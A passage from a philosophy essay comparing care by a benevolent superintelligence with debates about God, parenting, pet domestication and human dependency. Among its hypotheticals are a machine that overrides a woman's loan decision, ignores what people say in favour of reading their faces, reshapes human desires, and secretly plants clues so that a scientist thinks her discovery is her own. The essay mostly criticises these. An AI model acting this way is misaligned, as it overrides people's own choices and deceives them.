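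Kahane's 2011 paper also suggests that some people have built their identity so completely around independence that God's existence would rob their lives of meaning. Penner's *Personal Anti-Theism and the Meaningful Life Argument* develops this argument and then rejects it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Penner objects that people often reach a goal they thought would fulfil them and feel no more fulfilled than before, so they should not be confident about what gives their lives meaning. But this objection is also a reason to doubt the judgement of people who find meaning in God's care.

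### What perfect goodness guarantees

Kraay and Dragos make a more ambitious argument, which they compare to a judo move. Many philosophers think a perfectly good God would permit an evil only to secure a greater good or prevent something worse. On that view, if losing privacy is an evil, God must have a good enough reason to permit it. The worse the anti-theist says the loss is, the greater the compensating good must be, so God's existence cannot make the world far worse overall.

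Kahane, in *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?*, replies that this argument compares the wrong worlds. Suppose that the four possibilities have these values.

| | People exist | No people exist |
|---|---|---|
| God exists | 80 | 50 |
| God does not exist | 90 | 0 |

Suppose a world with God and people has a value of 80, a world with God but no people has a value of 50, and a world without God has a value of 90. A good God who is deciding whether to create people will create them, because 80 is more than 50. But someone who hopes that God does not exist is comparing 80 with 90. God's goodness does not guarantee that a world with God is the better of those two, because God cannot create a world that contains no God.

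The same gap would exist with a perfectly well-behaved machine. People could be certain that it was using its powers as well as possible and still wonder whether they would be better off if nobody had built it. If the machine concluded that they would be, however, it could switch itself off. Kahane considers a God who ends his own existence for people's sake, and thinks people would feel immense guilt. They might feel less guilty about a machine, but they would also lose its medicines.

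In *On Determining How Important It Is* (2012), Mawson doubts the whole comparison because theists and atheists each usually think one of the worlds being compared is impossible. Theists usually think God could not have failed to exist, while atheists usually think God could not have existed. Mawson suggests a way to compare the worlds anyway, but admits that it relies on controversial assumptions. Machines do not raise this problem, because people know what a world without superintelligence is like.

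Much of what people hope to get from God might not require God. Kahane notes that those who regret God's absence usually mention justice for people who were wronged, or seeing the dead again. He thinks a godless world could contain both, and that a relationship with "someone who is immensely powerful, knowledgeable and nice" could replace even one with a creator. Miksa disagrees, arguing that some forms of theism offer goods that nothing else could, such as an intimate, mutual relationship with perfection. A believer who wants God for that relationship has no reason to accept a machine instead, because a machine is not perfect. But Kahane's description fits a benevolent superintelligence quite well, and his conclusion that people should want the benefits without the superior being applies to it too. If only a superior being could supply those benefits, people would have to decide how much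 independence was worth giving up for them.

### Parents and permanent childhood

Kahane sums up his objection to God by saying that, if God existed, people would always stand to God as young children stand to their parents. But a four-year-old may have a wonderful life even though her parents know far more than she does and decide where she lives and when she goes to bed. So being cared for by a superior is not always bad.

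Good parents, however, try to make their care unnecessary. John Locke compared their authority to swaddling clothes, which loosen as the child grows. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future", so parents should not close off choices that their children will one day want to make for themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of parents who have a child only because they want a musician, an athlete or more help on the farm. Tocqueville thought the mild despotism he described would resemble a parent's authority if it prepared people for adulthood, but that it aimed to keep them children.

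"Permanent childhood" could describe someone who never developed adult abilities or a capable adult who knows far less than a superintelligence, but only the first has failed to grow up. Suppose a couple do everything for their son so well that at forty he is cheerful but cannot cook, choose a coat or settle a quarrel. He has missed a great deal because he never developed these abilities. A woman who raised three children and ran a bakery before a superintelligence arrived knows as little as a child compared with the machine, but she can still do everything she could do before. Many adults have a mother who is still wiser than they are, and nobody thinks this makes them children.

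Kraay and Dragos point out that children are properly subordinate to their parents. Kahane replies that this does not answer the worry about remaining a child forever, because children do not yet have the capacity for independence, and childhood is only a stage. In "What Is a Child?" (1999), the philosopher Tamar Schapiro argues that young children do not yet have a settled point of view from which to decide, so adults have to make some decisions for them and also have a duty to help them out of this condition. A parent may therefore take scissors away from a toddler. But a grown woman has her own point of view, even if she often decides badly, so a machine that cancelled her loan because her bakery would probably fail would be treating her like a child.

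The Catholic writer Peter Kreeft, whom Kahane quotes, calls eternal childhood a gift from Heaven and connects it with endless hope and progress. He is right that it can be good never to run out of things to learn, but a person can keep learning all her life and still run her own affairs as an adult. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that the unhurried play and curiosity of childhood are good for adults too, and that adults could have more of them if society were better arranged. A machine that did a baker's accounts could free her afternoons without making any decisions for her.

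Unlike a machine, parents were once children, and they grow old. A daughter whose father chose her school may later drive him to the hospital and help him choose a nursing home, so their roles reverse over a lifetime. People looked after by a machine that never aged or needed anything would never get to look after it in return.

### Dogs, cows and citizenship

In *Zoopolis* (2011), the Canadian writers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that pets' lifelong dependence need not be bad for them. Humans brought domesticated animals into their society and bred them until most could no longer live anywhere else. Donaldson and Kymlicka conclude that these animals are now members of that society and should be citizens, with a right to live there, interests that policies must take into account, and some say in how they live.

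Donaldson and Kymlicka borrow the idea of dependent agency from writers on disability. It means that someone may be able to act on her own preferences only with the help of a person who knows her well enough to interpret them. A dog can show that she wants to go out, dislikes the neighbour or would rather stay with her sister, even though she cannot vote. Cows can also have a good deal of choice. Rosamund Young, an English farmer, describes in *The Secret Life of Cows* (2003) how she lets her herd decide whether to shelter in the barn or stay outside.

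The legal scholars Gary Francione and Anna Charlton think domestication itself is wrong. They live with rescued dogs and believe people should look after existing animals but not breed more. In their view, humans have bred pets to be compliant and to depend on their owners for everything, including when they may eat and relieve themselves, and breeding more animals into that position is unjustified however kindly they are treated.

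Donaldson and Kymlicka agree that domesticating animals was wrong. But they point out that the right response to slavery was to make freed slaves and their descendants equal citizens, not to prevent them from having descendants. They also deny that dependence is undignified. When a dog nudges his bowl at dinner time, some people see a servile animal begging, while others see a member of the household who knows what he wants and how to ask for it.

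Some domestication clearly harms the animals. Breeders have given bulldogs such large heads that vets deliver most litters by caesarean section, and many of the dogs struggle to breathe. But these harms come from breeding for looks, and it is harder to say what a healthy sheepdog with a good home has lost. Francione and Charlton's argument is stronger as a warning against creating dependence than as a claim that every dependent animal has a bad life. That warning is relevant to machines because humans can still decide whether to depend on them, whereas dogs already depend on people.

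Dependence is also less secure when the keeper's reasons for care can disappear. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars had replaced them. Owners had fed most of those animals because they were useful. A machine that needed nothing from people would have no motive to exploit them as farmers exploit cattle, but it would need a reason other than their usefulness to look after them.

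Unlike pets, people can say what they want, so a machine could simply ask them. It might also read their wishes from their faces better than any owner can read a dog's. If it relied on that reading and ignored what they said, they would have less say than Young's cows. Over generations, it could also change what people want, as breeders have changed dogs. A docile population might then be content, but that would be poor evidence that the arrangement was good.

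### Adults who need care

People are independent for only part of their lives. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre complains that moral philosophers have usually written about the ill and disabled as "them", although everyone starts as an infant and most people later become ill or frail. He points out that nobody learns to reason independently without help, since children need adults to question their judgements and teach them to stand back from what they want at the moment.

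MacIntyre therefore thinks that people need "virtues of acknowledged dependence", such as gratitude and graceful acceptance of help, as well as the virtues of independent reasoning. He contrasts them with Aristotle's portrait of the great-souled man, who enjoys conferring benefits but is ashamed to receive them. In a good community, according to MacIntyre, people receive care from some and give it to others, without strictly tracking who owes what. A man whose parents nursed him through measles may return that care by sitting with a dying neighbour.

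Eva Feder Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) draws on her life with her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities and needs help with almost everything. Kittay describes Sesha's delight in music and in the people she loves. Sesha's carer, Peggy, once spent an exhausting session in the park trying to get Sesha to do her walking exercises. When Peggy gave up and sat down, she noticed Sesha moving her head oddly, then realized Sesha was watching a leaf fall. Peggy decided to work slowly, in Sesha's way, and thanked Sesha for being her teacher.

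Kittay's main argument is that society should support all its carers. Theories of justice often imagine society as cooperation between independent equals, which leaves out both those who cannot look after themselves and those who look after them. Most carers are women, and their work often leaves them poor and dependent on someone else's income. Kittay models the support she proposes on the doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby.

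Both books make a strong case that people can live well while depending heavily on others, and that this dependence often fosters trust and tenderness. But it doesn't follow that people would flourish more if they depended on others more, just as the value of being nursed is no reason to get injured. MacIntyre also describes a network in which people give as well as receive. If a machine did all the caring, people who had many chances to practise gratitude would still have few to practise generosity, because others would rarely need their care.

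A machine carer would remove the injustice that worries Kittay, because it would not lose wages or sleep. It might notice the falling leaf on the first day. But Sesha knows and loves Peggy in particular, and Peggy loves her. If a machine felt nothing, it could meet all of Sesha's needs without caring about her. A hedonist might say that this makes no difference to Sesha as long as she feels equally happy. Anyone who agrees with Nagel about the betrayed man would see a serious loss.

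### What each theory asks of a carer

Suppose a superintelligence looks after people so well that nobody is ill, poor or afraid. The four theories of wellbeing differ on how good these people's lives are.

| Theory | How well the cared-for life goes | What the carer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Very well, if it is pleasant throughout | Pleasant experience |
| Desire theories | Well, if people want this care and it doesn't frustrate their other desires | Care that people consent to |
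| Objective lists | Well, if it contains friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy | Room for autonomy and friendship |
| Perfectionism | Poorly, if people let their abilities decline | Occasions to exercise their powers |

Hedonism is the easiest theory for a carer to satisfy. Hedonists count Sesha's delight at full value and see nothing wrong with the cheerful forty-year-old who cannot choose a coat. They would even approve of the drugged water supply that Tasioulas objected to, as long as the drug was safe.

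On desire theories, the carer has to find out what people want, and some will want to be left alone. Consent is a useful safeguard because people usually know some of their own desires better than anyone else does. But a carer that could shape desires could get consent to almost anything. Desire theorists can reply by counting only informed desires, which excludes wants that someone would give up if she understood how she had acquired them. This reply helps less with people whose upbringing left them with no other wants to return to.

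Not every objective list includes autonomy, but under those that do, the carer must leave important decisions to people even when it would decide better. Friendship may be harder to protect. If the machine is always awake, never bored and remembers every story, people may gradually stop calling each other. They would then have fewer friends even though the machine had forbidden nothing, unless the machine itself could be a friend. Friends usually rely on each other and can let each other down. People could rely on a machine that needed nothing, but it would not rely on them and they could not let it down.

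Perfectionism sets the highest standard for care. On this view, care that removes every difficulty is worse for people than care that leaves some in place. Sesha is a hard case for the theory, which seems to imply that her life must go badly because she will never develop some central human capacities. MacIntyre's version is more inclusive because it also counts the capacities that people exercise in giving and receiving care. Sesha can love the people around her, and a carer who gives her time to do so helps her exercise one of her most important capacities.

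### Holding back help

A carer could try to satisfy all four theories by doing less. Parents at a playground often stand near the climbing frame with their hands in their pockets, ready to catch a child but letting her find the next foothold. To decide when to do this, let $a$ be the extra value to a person of doing something herself, $p$ the extra chance that she fails without help, and $c$ the cost of failure. Holding back is better for her when

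$$a > p \times c.$$

Suppose a woman wants to bake her own bread, with $a = 2$, $p = 0.3$ and $c = 1$. The expected loss from failure is $pc = 0.3$, which is less than $a$, so the machine should not interfere. If she wants to work out her own dose of insulin, with $a = 2$, $p = 0.01$ and $c = 1{,}000$, the expected loss is 10, which is more than $a$, so the machine should check her arithmetic.

The theories differ on what determines $a$. For a hedonist, it is the extra pleasure the woman gets from doing the task herself. For a desire theorist, it depends on how much she wants to do it. A perfectionist may give it a high value even if she hates doing the task, and so might recommend more hardship than anyone would choose. The formula also doesn't settle who should decide. If autonomy matters, the woman should usually be able to refuse help with the insulin as well, once she understands the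 danger.

Theologians have long debated how much help a good carer may withhold. John Hick argued in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966) that God leaves people in a dangerous world because they could not develop courage or compassion in a perfectly safe one. Critics reply that a child who dies of leukaemia at three has no time to develop anything, and that letting her die to improve her neighbours would be monstrous. The same objection applies to a machine that withholds a cure. A machine can still let people bake their own bread, settle their own quarrels and climb mountains, but if Hick is right that some virtues need real danger, a machine that prevents every disaster will also give people fewer occasions for courage.

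The carer could also hide its help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that a hidden God may be better for people than an obvious one, because they can feel private and independent while still receiving the benefits. A machine might similarly plant clues in a laboratory so that a biologist believed she had found a cure by herself. A hedonist could approve, but on the other theories the biologist would be like Nozick's deceived artist, because she wanted to discover something and the machine only made her think she had.

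Adults can avoid this deception because, unlike toddlers and dogs, they can agree in advance on what the carer should leave alone. The biologist could ask the machine to warn her only about dangerous experiments. A town could decide to teach its own children and let the machine answer the teachers' questions. They would know more help was available and would sometimes be tempted to ask for it, but the bread, the lessons and the mistakes would really be theirs.
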